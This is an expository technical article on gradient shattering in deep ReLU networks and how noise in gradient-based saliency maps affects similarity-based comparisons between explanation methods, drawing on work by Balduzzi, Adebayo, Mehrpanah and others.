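# Gradient shattering noise in saliency maps and its effect on comparisons between explanation methods

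## Saliency maps, noise and the ways they are compared

A saliency map, or attribution map, assigns each input feature a score for how much it matters to a given output of a neural network. In an image classifier, the features are pixels, and researchers usually display the map as a picture in which bright pixels have high scores. An attribution method produces such a map from a model and an input. Dozens of these methods exist. Since nobody knows the true map for a real network, researchers often judge a method by comparing its maps with other maps, by eye or with a numerical similarity score.

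Saliency maps built from gradients often contain noise that looks like television static. One proposed cause is gradient shattering, in which a network's gradients at different inputs become less correlated as the network gets deeper. Whatever its cause, the noise affects the similarity scores between maps, and therefore how explanation methods are judged.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made such a comparison in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, using Inception v3, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and a photograph of a junco, a small bird. The map made from the network's gradient was a scatter of speckles. Guided Backpropagation, a method that alters how gradients travel back through the network, produced clean outlines of the bird, much as an edge detector would. The researchers then replaced the network's weights with random values, one block of layers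 at a time from the output end, until no learned weights remained. The gradient map became unrelated to the original, while the Guided Backpropagation map hardly changed.

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that Guided Backpropagation cannot help with tasks such as debugging a model, because its maps barely depend on what the model has learned. The result is harder to interpret for the gradient. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) pointed out that a map of pure random noise would also change completely, and so score very well. They also blurred the regions each map scored highest and measured how far the model's output fell, and Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the gradient on this test. So the gradient's large change could come from its sensitivity to the learned weights, its noise, or both.

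### The attribution methods

Here $f(x)$ is the score that a network gives to one class, and $x_i$ is the value of input feature $i$. Most networks in this literature use the ReLU (rectifier) activation function, $\max(0,a)$, which passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Its slope is 1 where the unit is on and 0 where it is off. A network of ReLUs and linear layers is therefore piecewise linear, so its gradient stays constant until some unit switches on or off, and then it jumps.

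The input gradient, $\partial f/\partial x_i$, is the simplest saliency map. It measures how fast the class score changes when feature $i$ changes by a tiny amount. For a linear model $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, it is the pair of weights $(w_1,w_2)$. A colour image has three derivatives per pixel, and *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) notes that the original proposal kept the largest absolute value of the three, which discards the sign. Anyone comparing maps has to report whether they kept the sign.

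Gradient × Input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. This makes the maps sharper, but some of the sharpness comes from the input image. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) warn in *SmoothGrad* that an edge in the image can create an edge in the map even where the gradient has none, and that a pixel with value 0 always scores 0.

Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, often a black image, to the input, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

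$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$. For a linear model with weights $w$ they are $(x_i-x'_i)\,w_i$. (Adebayo and colleagues print half of this. That must be a slip, since the halved scores would no longer add up to the change in output.)

SmoothGrad adds random Gaussian noise to the image $n$ times and averages the resulting gradient maps, $\frac1n\sum_{k}\nabla f(x+\varepsilon_k)$. Smilkov and colleagues, who introduced it, average signed gradients, so positive and negative fluctuations can cancel. Some later descriptions instead put absolute values inside the average. Sarpong and Commey (2026) do this in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, while noting that only the signed version is the gradient of a smoothed model. Absolute values prevent the cancellation, so two programs called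 SmoothGrad may remove different amounts of noise from the map.

*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced Guided Backpropagation. In ordinary backpropagation, a ReLU passes the backward signal $R$ wherever its forward input $a$ was positive. Guided Backpropagation also requires $R$ to be positive, so the unit passes back $\mathbf 1[a>0]\,\mathbf 1[R>0]\,R$. The result is no longer the derivative of $f$, which makes this a modified backpropagation method.

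Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) belongs to the same family. It starts from the output score and hands it down layer by layer, and each unit $j$ divides its share $R_j$ among the units $i$ below in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}w_{i'j}}\,R_j .$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight between the two units. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) proves that LRP reduces to Gradient × Input when all activations are piecewise linear and the calculation includes the bias terms. Under these conditions, any noise in the gradient also appears in basic LRP maps. The equivalence does not hold for variants that treat positive and negative contributions differently, and these are the variants that tend to give clean maps. Readers therefore need to know which LRP rule was used to judge how noisy a map is likely to be.

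Grad-CAM works further up the network, at the last convolutional layer. It weights each feature map $A^k$ in that layer by $\alpha_k$, the gradient of the class score averaged over the map's positions, and computes $\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\big)$. In ResNet-50, a common classifier, the result is a grid of only 7 × 7 values, which software interpolates to the size of the image. Fel attributes the smooth look of Grad-CAM maps to this interpolation. Interpolating 49 values over about 50,000 pixels would make almost any map look smooth, so a smooth Grad-CAM map is not evidence that the gradient at the pixels is well behaved.

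### Three correlations under one word

Covariance measures whether two lists of numbers rise and fall together. For lists $u$ and $v$ of length $n$, with means $\bar u$ and $\bar v$, it is

$$\mathrm{cov}(u,v)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (u_i-\bar u)(v_i-\bar v).$$

Correlation is the covariance of two lists of numbers divided by the product of their standard deviations, so it lies between −1 and 1. White noise is a random signal whose values at different points are uncorrelated, so knowing one value doesn't help a linear model predict the next. A correlation depends on which two lists are compared, and papers on saliency maps use at least three different pairs, often without stating which.

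Shattering concerns gradients at different inputs. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, take the derivative $g$ of a network's output with respect to one unit and compare its values at two inputs, $x$ and $y$. The correlation between them is

$$\rho(x,y)=\frac{\langle g(x)\,g(y)\rangle}{\sqrt{\langle g(x)^2\rangle}\,\sqrt{\langle g(y)^2\rangle}},$$

where angle brackets stand for an average over random draws of the network's weights. In plain deep networks this correlation sinks towards zero with depth. Their cleanest demonstration uses networks that take a single number as input, evaluated at 256 points between −2 and 2. A saliency map for such a network would consist of one score. It has no neighbouring pixels, so it cannot have visible grain, and yet its gradient shatters. The analysis also applies to networks at initialisation, before any training.

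A saliency map looks grainy when neighbouring pixels within the map are weakly correlated. In a photograph, adjacent pixels mostly resemble each other, and where they do not, the picture looks like static. Descriptions of gradient maps as noisy refer to this low correlation. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), for example, calls them visually cluttered.

Much of the literature infers grain in saliency maps directly from gradient shattering. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, report that the gradient "locally resembles white noise" and infer that an explanation built on it would inherit the noise. In their illustration, consecutive video frames of a weightlifter are fed to VGG-16, another image classifier, and the gradient changes much faster than the prediction. The plot shows change from frame to frame, but it doesn't show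 whether adjacent pixels in any one frame's map agree. Binder and colleagues call the grain itself "gradient shattering noise", and Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, also infer noise in attribution maps directly from gradients that shatter with depth.

Smilkov and colleagues moved a trained Inception network's input along a path so short that the first and last images look identical, and found that the derivatives at a single pixel swung widely along the way. They conjectured that these swings are linked to the visible noise in saliency maps, but left open the possibility that the scattered pixels are central to the network's decision. Eight years later, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes it as uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the learned model or results from the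 limits of the attribution method.

A saliency map can look noisy without gradient shattering, so linking the two requires separate evidence. A linear model with random weights has the same gradient at every input, so its gradient does not shatter, but Adebayo and colleagues observe that its gradient map is an image of white noise. Conceivably, a gradient could also shatter without any single map looking grainy, if it jumped from one broad, smooth blob to an unrelated smooth blob between two nearly identical photographs.

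Similarity scores measure the agreement between two maps at the same pixels. The structural similarity index (SSIM), a patch-by-patch image score, includes the covariance between the two maps in each patch, while the Spearman rank correlation compares the rank orders of their pixel scores. The Spearman correlation does not depend on which pixels are neighbours, so shuffling the pixels of both maps in the same way leaves it unchanged, even though both maps then look like static.

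Four small maps of 16 pixels make the difference concrete. A plus stands for a score of 1 and a minus for −1.

```
   A            B            C            D
+ + - -      + + + +      + + - +      - + - +
+ + - -      + + + +      - + + -      - + + -
+ + - -      - - - -      - - + -      - + + -
+ + - -      - - - -      - - + +      - - + +
```

Each map has mean 0 and variance 1, so the average product over its 24 pairs of adjacent pixels can serve as its neighbour correlation. In each of the smooth maps, A and B, 20 pairs match and 4 do not, which gives (20 − 4)/24 = 0.67. In each of the grainy maps, C and D, 12 pairs match and 12 do not, which gives 0. The grainy maps nevertheless correlate more strongly with each other than the smooth maps do. A and B agree at 8 of the 16 pixels, for a correlation of 0, while C and D agree at 14, for a correlation of (14 − 2)/16 = 0.75.

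Noise lowers the similarity score between two saliency maps only when it differs between them. If both maps contain the same noise, it raises the score. A similarity score alone therefore can't establish whether the maps are noisy.

### Three comparisons

Researchers put such scores to three main uses, which differ in what they hold constant and in which result they hope for.

| Comparison | Held constant | Changed | Result usually hoped for |
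|---|---|---|---|
| Method against method | Model and input | Attribution method | High similarity, though it is unclear how high |
| Trained model against randomised model | Method, input and architecture | Learned weights, replaced by random ones | Low similarity |
| One training run against another | Method, input, architecture and training data | Random choices in training, such as the starting weights | High similarity |

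Comparisons between explanation methods tend to show little agreement. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Krishna and colleagues in which the median Spearman correlation between explanations of the same prediction, across six methods and four tasks, was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey attribute such disagreement largely to the methods' different assumptions, for instance about the baseline. That is plausible, but noise that differs from map to map would also lower the correlation, and the median alone is not enough to distinguish the two causes.

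The comparison with a randomised model, used in the junco example, is called the model randomisation test. Comparisons between training runs address a different concern, that a map may reflect chance features of one run more than anything the architecture reliably learns from the data. Fel's thesis addresses a related concern with a metric, based on algorithmic stability, for finding models whose explanations are general and consistent.

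Noise that differs from map to map moves the similarity score towards zero in all three comparisons. This helps a noisy method in the comparison with a randomised model, where low similarity counts as a pass, but hurts it in the comparison between training runs, where low similarity counts as instability.

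## How gradients lose correlation as a network gets deeper

Balduzzi and colleagues found that in a deep network with random weights, the gradient can keep a normal size at every input and still be almost uncorrelated from one input to the next. Gradients can therefore shatter without vanishing or exploding, two older problems in which the gradient shrinks towards zero or grows out of control as it passes back through the layers. A careful choice of starting weights largely prevents those two problems.

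### A network with one input

They gave the one-input network 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer and plotted its derivative $df/dx$ over the grid of 256 inputs. With linear units the plot would be a horizontal line, but with ReLUs it jumps wherever a unit switches on or off.

With a single hidden layer, unit $i$ switches on when $x$ rises above its bias $b_i$, and from then on it adds its output weight $w_i$ to the slope:

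$$\frac{df}{dx}=\sum_{i:\,b_i<x} w_i .$$

As $x$ increases, it passes one bias after another, and each adds one more random weight to the sum. The gradient is therefore a random walk, and it approaches Brownian motion, its continuous version, as the number of units grows. Neighbouring points on a random walk are strongly correlated because their sums share most of their terms. If 100 units are on at one input and the same 100 plus 20 more are on at another, the covariance of the two gradients is 100 times the variance of a single weight, and their correlation is $100/\sqrt{100\times120}=0.91$.

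The plot for 24 layers looks like white noise. A unit in a late layer receives a zigzag function of $x$, so it can switch on and off many times over the interval, and the number of jumps in the gradient can grow exponentially with depth. Balduzzi and colleagues also computed the autocorrelation, which compares the gradient at one grid point with the gradient a fixed number of steps away, and averaged it over 20 runs. The autocorrelation quickly came to resemble that of white noise as they added layers. The 24-layer network used mean-centring, which subtracts the average of each unit's input over the data from that input and will matter later.

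### Counting paths

The main theorem explains this loss of correlation by counting paths through the network. In a network with $L$ layers of $N$ units each, a path runs from a starting unit to the output, passing through one unit per layer. By the chain rule, a path contributes the product of its $L$ weights to the derivative if it is active, meaning every ReLU along it is on, and nothing otherwise. The gradient is the sum of these products over all active paths.

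Balduzzi and colleagues draw every weight independently, with mean 0 and variance $2/N$, a standard choice for ReLU networks. The product of the weights along one path then has mean 0 and variance $(2/N)^L$. Two different paths are uncorrelated, even if they share weights, because at least one weight belongs to only one of them and has mean 0. For the paths $w_1w_2$ and $w_1w_3$, for example, the average of their product is $\langle w_1^2\rangle\langle w_2\rangle\langle w_3\rangle=0$.

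The variance of the gradient at an input is therefore the number of active paths times $(2/N)^L$. The covariance between the gradients at two inputs is the number of paths active for both, times the same factor. To count the paths, Balduzzi and colleagues assume a "typical" pair of inputs: half the units in each layer are on for each input, and a quarter are on for both. This gives

$$\text{variance}=\Big(\frac N2\Big)^L\Big(\frac 2N\Big)^L=1,\qquad \text{covariance}=\Big(\frac N4\Big)^L\Big(\frac 2N\Big)^L=\frac1{2^L}.$$

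Both variances are 1, so the covariance is also the correlation. For $L=10$ it is 1/1024, or about 0.001, and for $L=24$ it is about 0.00000006. In each layer, half of the units that are on for the first input are off for the second, so half of the remaining shared paths drop out. The width $N$ cancels, so making the layers wider does not increase the correlation.

The calculation treats the pattern of active units as fixed while it averages over the weights, although in a real network the weights determine the pattern. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up is convenient. If it were changed, they expect the contrast between fast and slow decay would remain but the exact numbers would not.

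### How many units two inputs share

A quarter is the share to expect if each unit tossed a fair coin for each input. Similar inputs, however, tend to switch on the same units. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, give the exact share for a very wide ReLU layer with random weights. If the signals that reach the layer from the two inputs have correlation $\rho$, the fraction of units on for both is

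$$\frac14+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}.$$

This share is a quarter when $\rho=0$ and a half when $\rho=1$. Each layer multiplies the correlation between the gradients by twice the share, so the factor is a half for unrelated signals and 1 for identical ones.

The value of $\rho$ also rises with depth. Tsuchida, Roosta-Khorasani and Gallagher (2018) proved in *Invariance of Weight Distributions in Rectified MLPs* that the angle between the signals from any two inputs shrinks to zero with depth in wide random ReLU networks. Later layers therefore reduce the correlation between gradients less than earlier ones do. Applying the formulas of St-Arnaud and colleagues to ten successive layers of a very wide network without biases gives the following results.

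| Pair of inputs | Correlation between gradients after 10 layers |
|---|---|
| A quarter of units shared in every layer, as the theorem assumes | 0.001 |
| Cosine similarity 0 | 0.03 |
| Cosine similarity 0.9 | 0.28 |
| Cosine similarity 0.99 | 0.65 |

Even for unrelated inputs, the theorem underestimates the correlation by a factor of more than 30, and for two nearly identical inputs most of the correlation remains. The error grows with depth. According to *Why Do Deep Residual Networks Generalize Better than Deep Feedforward Networks?* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2020), the correlation between the gradients at layer $\ell$ of an $L$-layer network of this kind falls roughly as $(\ell/L)^3$. Doubling the depth from 50 to 100 layers therefore divides the correlation by about 8, whereas under the theorem it would be divided by $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$.

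Other theoretical work is consistent with this. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *Mean-field Behaviour of Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish initial weights that make the signals from any two inputs become alike exponentially fast with depth from weights that keep them apart. On the boundary between the two regimes, called the edge of chaos, the signals become alike only at a polynomial rate. For ReLUs without biases, the boundary is at a weight variance of $2/N$, the value in the theorem. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) adds that random ReLU networks of fixed depth behave much like random linear functions, whose gradient is the same everywhere, and that extremely deep ones are essentially constant.

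The theorem fits better once the network includes batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each unit's input to mean 0 and variance 1 over a batch of examples. Balduzzi and colleagues measured the shared fraction in 100 random networks with 100 units per layer. It stayed at a quarter on average with batch normalisation, but climbed with depth without it. Daneshmand, Joudaki and Bach (2021) help explain this in *Batch Normalization Orthogonalizes Representations in Deep Random Networks*. They proved that alternating random linear layers with batch normalisation makes the signals from different inputs increasingly orthogonal, up to an error that shrinks with width. Orthogonal signals correspond to $\rho=0$, which gives a shared fraction of a quarter. Exponential shattering is therefore best understood as a property of plain networks with batch normalisation or a similar step, such as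 the mean-centring in the 24-layer example.

### Why skip connections help

A skip connection carries a layer's input around the layer and adds it to the output. Networks built this way are called residual networks, or ResNets, and the part that the connection bypasses is the residual branch. Balduzzi and colleagues analysed a simplified version,

$$\mathbf x_l=\alpha\big(\mathbf x_{l-1}+\beta\,\mathbf W^l\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{BN}(\mathbf x_{l-1}))\big),$$

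where BN stands for batch normalisation and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fixed scaling factors.

The skip path has no ReLU on it, so it stays open for every input and adds the same term to the gradient at both members of a pair. Without batch normalisation, and with $\alpha=\beta=1$, each layer contributes 1 to the variance through the skip path and another 1 through the branch, so the variance doubles. It contributes 1 to the covariance through the skip path but only ½ through the branch, because the two inputs share only half of the active paths there. After $L$ layers the variance is $2^L$, the covariance is $(3/2)^L$, and the correlation is

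$$\Big(\frac{3/2}{2}\Big)^L=\Big(\frac34\Big)^L .$$

For 10 layers the correlation is 0.06, well above the plain network's 0.001, but for 100 layers it is still practically zero. Setting $\alpha=1/\sqrt2$ stops the variance from growing but does not change the correlation.

Batch normalisation on the branch slows the decay of the correlation. Each block adds about 1 to the variance of the signal, so the signal entering block $l$ has variance of about $l$, and normalising it divides the branch by $\sqrt l$. The block then multiplies the gradient variance by $1+1/l$ and the covariance by $1+1/(2l)$. Over $L$ layers the variance grows to about $L$ and the covariance to about $\sqrt L$, so the correlation falls only as $1/\sqrt L$.

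Scaling the branch by a small $\beta$ slows the decay further. The variance becomes $1+\beta^2(L-1)$ and the covariance is close to its square root, so the correlation is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\beta^2(L-1)}} .$$

At 100 layers, this gives a correlation of 0.7 for $\beta=0.1$ and 0.1 for $\beta=1$, the values that Balduzzi and colleagues report. Their theorem gives the correlation as $1/(\beta\sqrt L)$, which holds only when $\beta^2L$ is large. For $\beta=0.1$ and $L=100$, this approximation gives 1 instead of 0.7.

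Batch normalisation therefore increases shattering in a plain network but reduces it in a residual one. In a plain network without it, by layer 50 most units are either on for every input or off for every input. Such units act as linear units or contribute nothing, so the network wastes most of its capacity, but its gradients shatter more slowly. With batch normalisation, each unit is on for about half the inputs, so the network uses more of its capacity, but its gradients shatter exponentially with depth. Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* that batch normalisation without skip connections also makes gradients explode with depth. In a residual network, batch normalisation shrinks the branch relative to the skip path, which helps preserve the correlation between gradients.

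De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, tested whether this shrinking is what makes very deep residual networks trainable. They trained networks of 16, 100 and 1,000 layers on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. With batch normalisation, the 1,000-layer network reached 94.6% accuracy. Without it, but with each branch multiplied at the start of training by one over the square root of the number of blocks, the network reached 94.2%. Dividing each block by $\sqrt2$ instead, which keeps the size of the signal stable, gave 88.9% at 100 layers, and training failed at 1,000 layers. These results are consistent with the $(3/4)^L$ decay harming training. However, De and Smith did not measure gradient correlations, and they explain their result by how close each block is to passing its input through unchanged.

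Scaling the branch by one over the square root of the depth also appears in other analyses. Balduzzi and colleagues considered a modified highway network, in which fixed weights $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, with $\gamma_1^2+\gamma_2^2=1$, mix the skip path and the branch. With $\gamma_2=1/\sqrt L$, the correlation settles at $1/\sqrt e$, or about 0.61, however deep the network is, but each layer does less as the depth increases.

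Singh and Singh (2026) found an effect similar to shattering but milder in networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh (*Critical initialization destabilizes higher input derivatives in wide scalar-input networks*). Their network, like that of Balduzzi and colleagues, takes a single number as input. At the edge of chaos, the variance of the first derivative does not change with depth, but the variance of the second derivative grows in proportion to depth. The second derivative measures how fast the gradient changes, so the mean squared change in the gradient over a small input step also grows in proportion to depth. They also proved that the variance of every derivative stays bounded in residual networks with branches scaled by $1/\sqrt L$.

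### Evidence from photographs

Because the theorems cover fully connected layers and image classifiers are mostly convolutional, Balduzzi and colleagues built convolutional networks of 2, 4, 10, 24 and 50 layers, with and without skip connections, and computed gradients for batches of 256 CIFAR-10 images. They ordered the images to group those with similar gradients in the two-layer networks, and kept that order for the deeper ones. The visible blocks of correlated gradients soon disappeared with depth in the plain networks, but were still apparent at 50 layers in the residual networks with $\beta=0.1$.

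To put a number on this, they arranged the input gradients of a batch as the columns of a matrix $\Delta$ and computed its effective rank,

$$r(\Delta)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Delta^\top\Delta)}{\lVert\Delta\rVert_2^2},$$

where the numerator is the sum of the squares of all the entries and the denominator is the square of the largest singular value. If all 256 gradients are identical, the effective rank is 1. If they are all orthogonal and of equal length, it is 256. Dividing by the effective rank of a matrix of independent Gaussian noise of the same shape gives the relative effective rank, which approaches 1 as the gradients become as unrelated as noise. Averaged over 30 batches, it rose much faster with depth in the plain networks than in the residual ones, and a smaller $\beta$ slowed the rise, as the theorem predicts.

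The average gradient over a batch, relative to its spread, also shrank faster with depth in the plain networks. Averaging unrelated gradients mostly cancels them out, and Balduzzi and colleagues consider this a reason deep plain networks are hard to train.

These results support the theory for convolutional layers, within limits. Both kinds of network used batch normalisation, under which the quarter assumption holds best, so the experiment does not establish exponential decay in networks without it. The images were drawn at random from the collection and were not near-copies of one another. The effective rank, like the Spearman correlation, does not depend on which pixels are neighbours, so it cannot be used to tell whether a map looks grainy.

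### Starting from a network that looks linear

If shattering makes deep networks hard to train, then removing it at the start should help. Balduzzi and colleagues did this with a "looks linear" initialisation. Each layer passes on both $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-\mathbf x)$, and the next layer begins with the same weights for both, but with opposite signs:

$$\mathbf W\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf x)-\mathbf W\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-\mathbf x)=\mathbf W\mathbf x .$$

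The network starts out as a linear function, so its gradient is the same at every input. It becomes nonlinear as training moves the two sets of weights apart.

They trained such networks on CIFAR-10 at depths of up to 198 layers, ten models for each setting, and compared them with residual networks, ordinary ReLU networks and networks with paired ReLUs but the usual starting weights. The ordinary networks and those with paired ReLUs alone got steadily worse with depth. At 198 layers the ordinary ReLU network fell below the 40% accuracy of a linear classifier. The networks that started out linear had no skip connections but performed about as well as the residual networks.

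Balduzzi and colleagues took this to confirm that shattering hampers training. The comparison with paired ReLUs and the usual weights rules out the paired units as the cause. But the linear-looking networks also started from orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of a signal, while the others did not. Sankararaman, De and colleagues (2019) proved in *The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion* that in deep linear networks, orthogonal weights alone remove the effect of depth on how strongly the gradients of different examples conflict. Some of the improvement may therefore come from orthogonality, and a fair test would give all the networks orthogonal weights.

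### What happens after training

Saliency maps usually explain trained networks, to which none of the theorems applies. Balduzzi and colleagues wrote that shattering "should decrease during training", but did not prove or measure this. They called the effect of shattering on training an important open problem.

At least one result goes against their expectation. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) studies networks trained on images that have been altered by a single gradient step to fool them. It compares the input gradient at an image with the gradient at a slightly perturbed copy. At the start of training, the two gradients are highly aligned in both deep and shallow networks, which agrees with the high correlations for similar inputs in the table above. Later in training, the alignment can drop sharply. In a small convolutional network, it dropped because the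 perturbation had begun to switch ReLUs on and off. This kind of adversarial training is a special case, but it shows that training can make nearby gradients less alike.

Most other measurements concern a different gradient, the one with respect to the network's weights. Sankararaman and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, drew 100 pairs of batches at the end of each epoch, and computed the cosine similarity between the two weight gradients in each pair. In plain networks of 16 to 40 layers, the gradients conflicted more strongly as depth increased. Skip connections or batch normalisation alone reduced the conflict somewhat, but only the two together kept it relatively low in networks of up to 100 layers. *Is Batch Norm unique?* (2020) tracked similar correlations over the first 2,000 training steps of a 26-layer residual network and found that most normalisation methods,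 when used with skip connections, avoided such conflict early in training.

Sankararaman and colleagues also disagree with Balduzzi and colleagues about which correlations harm training. In Sankararaman and colleagues' analysis, uncorrelated gradients do not interfere with one another, and only negative correlations slow training. Their wider networks trained faster even though the similarities between gradients clustered more tightly around zero. They mistakenly describe the 2017 result as showing that gradients become increasingly negatively correlated with depth. In Balduzzi and colleagues' theorem, the correlation is positive and falls towards zero.

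Weight gradients are also a poor substitute for input gradients. In the wide plain networks that Huang and colleagues studied, the correlation between input gradients goes to zero with depth, but the similarity between weight gradients tends to ¼ for any two distinct inputs. This is because the weight gradient pools all the layers, and gradients near the output have hardly begun to shatter. The limit of ¼ is the average of $(\ell/L)^3$ over the layers. *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization* (2020) points out that the average cosine between gradients gives very small gradients as much influence as large ones, and proposes a measure that retains their size.

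There is little evidence on how the correlation of input gradients changes with depth in trained networks, and there appears to be none for trained transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Recent work still concentrates on theory for random weights, as Singh and Singh do, or draws on the 2017 result. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) builds on the finding that the correlation between the signals from two inputs converges as a power law in depth when the starting weights are at a critical setting, and exponentially otherwise. *Accelerated Training through Iterative Gradient Propagation Along the Residual Path* (2025) cites shattering as one of the problems that residual connections address, and notes that transformers have adopted these connections.

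Nearly all modern networks have skip connections, so the theory gives some reason to expect less shattering in them than in plain networks of the same depth. Measuring the shattering in a particular trained model requires computing that model's input gradients at pairs of inputs and correlating them, because the theory does not give a number for individual models.

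## Why the saliency map of a trained network looks grainy

The shattering theorems compare an untrained network's gradients at two inputs, but a grainy saliency map is usually a single gradient of a trained network. Shattering can cause the grain only if the trained network's gradient still changes sharply between similar inputs and those changes produce differences between neighbouring pixels in the map.

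Convolutional networks provide a possible link. Suppose that a network applies the same filters at every pixel position and averages the results over all positions at the end. Apart from effects at the border, shifting the image by one pixel then leaves the class score unchanged and shifts the gradient by one pixel. If $Sx$ is the image $x$ shifted one pixel to the left, and $p+1$ is the pixel to the right of $p$, then

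$$\big[\nabla f(x)\big]_{p+1}=\big[\nabla f(Sx)\big]_{p}.$$

Comparing two neighbouring pixels in one map is therefore the same as comparing one pixel's score for the image with its score for the shifted copy. If the gradients at these two images are unrelated, the map looks like static.

The link is weaker in real classifiers. Most skip positions as they shrink the image, and some have fully connected layers that treat each position differently. A photograph also closely resembles its shifted copy, and in wide random networks of moderate depth, the gradients at similar inputs keep much of their correlation.

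Adding faint noise to the image can rule out shattering as the cause of the grain. Shattering noise has to change when the input changes, so if the grain stays the same, something else is causing it. If the grain does change and shattering is the cause, the grain should also be stronger in deeper networks and weaker in networks with skip connections.

### Sharp changes in the learned function

Any saliency map can be written as a sum of waves across the image. Low spatial frequencies produce broad patches, and high ones produce values that alternate from pixel to pixel. The power spectrum $S(\omega)$ gives the strength of each frequency $\omega$. White noise has equal power at all frequencies, while photographs have most of their power at low ones.

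Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, summarise the spectrum of a map by its expected frequency,

$$\mathrm{EF}=\int \omega\,S(\omega)\,d\omega ,$$

where they scale $S$ so that it sums to one. A map with 90% of its power at frequency 1 and 10% at frequency 50 has an expected frequency of 5.9. Before computing the spectrum, they replace the scores in each map by their ranks, so that a few extreme pixels don't dominate.

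They trace a high expected frequency to sharp changes in the function that the network has learned. That function has its own spectrum, in which frequency means how fast the output varies as pixel values change. They prove that, for images in which neighbouring pixels are similar, a network whose function has more power at high frequencies also has gradient maps with more power at high spatial frequencies.

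The proof replaces the trained network with a kernel machine, a weighted sum of similarity functions centred on the training images. For wide ReLU networks, this function resembles the Laplace kernel $e^{-|t|}$, where $t$ is the difference between two inputs. The kernel has a corner at $t=0$, where its slope jumps from $+1$ to $-1$. Wherever the brightness curves of the image and a training image cross along a row of pixels, $t$ passes through zero, and the jump in slope leaves a sharp edge in the gradient map. A smoother kernel, such as a Gaussian, has no corner and leaves no edge.

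One weakness of this argument is that it applies the kernel to one position at a time, whereas a network's kernel compares whole images. The gradient of the whole-image Laplace kernel $e^{-\lVert x-x'\rVert}$ is proportional to $x-x'$, the difference between two photographs, which is about as smooth as the photographs themselves. The theorem is therefore better read as a motivation for the experiment than as an explanation of the grain.

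For the experiment, Mehrpanah and colleagues trained networks that differed only in how sharply their activation function bends. They used softplus,

$$\frac1\beta\ln\big(1+e^{\beta x}\big),$$

which approximates a ReLU smoothed by a Gaussian and approaches the ordinary ReLU as $\beta$ grows. The networks were plain convolutional ones with three layers for Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), four for CIFAR-10 and five for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet that they used at two image sizes. They stopped training at a fixed validation accuracy for each dataset, between 60% and 80%, to keep the networks comparable, and repeated each setting with ten random seeds.

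On average, the expected frequency rose with $\beta$ on all three datasets. For Imagenette, it was 0.390 with ReLUs and 0.202 with softplus at $\beta=0.9$ (both multiplied by 10,000). This is good evidence that the sharp bend of the ReLU contributes to the grain, at least in small convolutional networks. In networks trained for about 200 epochs without the accuracy limit, the trend remained but was less clear, and the smoother networks reached lower accuracy.

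They also found that depth had little effect on the spectrum, while skip connections slightly increased the high-frequency power and batch normalisation increased it considerably. The results for depth and skip connections do not support shattering as the cause, and may contradict it. However, these networks had only a few layers, and in the experiments of Balduzzi and colleagues the contrast between plain and residual networks developed over dozens of layers. The batch normalisation result fits both accounts, because batch normalisation also speeds up shattering in plain networks. Shattering is therefore an unlikely cause of the grain in shallow networks, but the ablations provide little evidence about deep ones.

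In a vision transformer trained on Imagenette, the order was reversed, with an expected frequency of 0.239 for ReLUs and 0.248 for GELU, a smoother activation function. Mehrpanah and colleagues suggest that a transformer's kernel may have a different shape from the one in their theory.

The most direct way to test whether sharp bends in the activation function cause the grain in another model is to retrain the same architecture with a smoother activation function. If the grain persists at equal accuracy, the bends are not its main source.

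### Differentiation amplifies ripples

Taking a derivative magnifies rapid variation in any function. The derivative of $\sin(\omega x)$ is $\omega\cos(\omega x)$, so a wave of frequency $\omega$ gains a factor of $\omega$. Consider

$$f(x)=\sin x+0.01\sin(100x),\qquad f'(x)=\cos x+\cos(100x).$$

The ripple is 1% as large as the main wave in the function, but just as large in the derivative.

Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) generalise this to classifiers in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*. They prove that the gradient acts as a high-pass filter, strengthening high frequencies relative to low ones, and that squaring the gradient multiplies the power at each frequency by $\omega^2$. They give this as one reason gradient maps usually look scattered and noisy.

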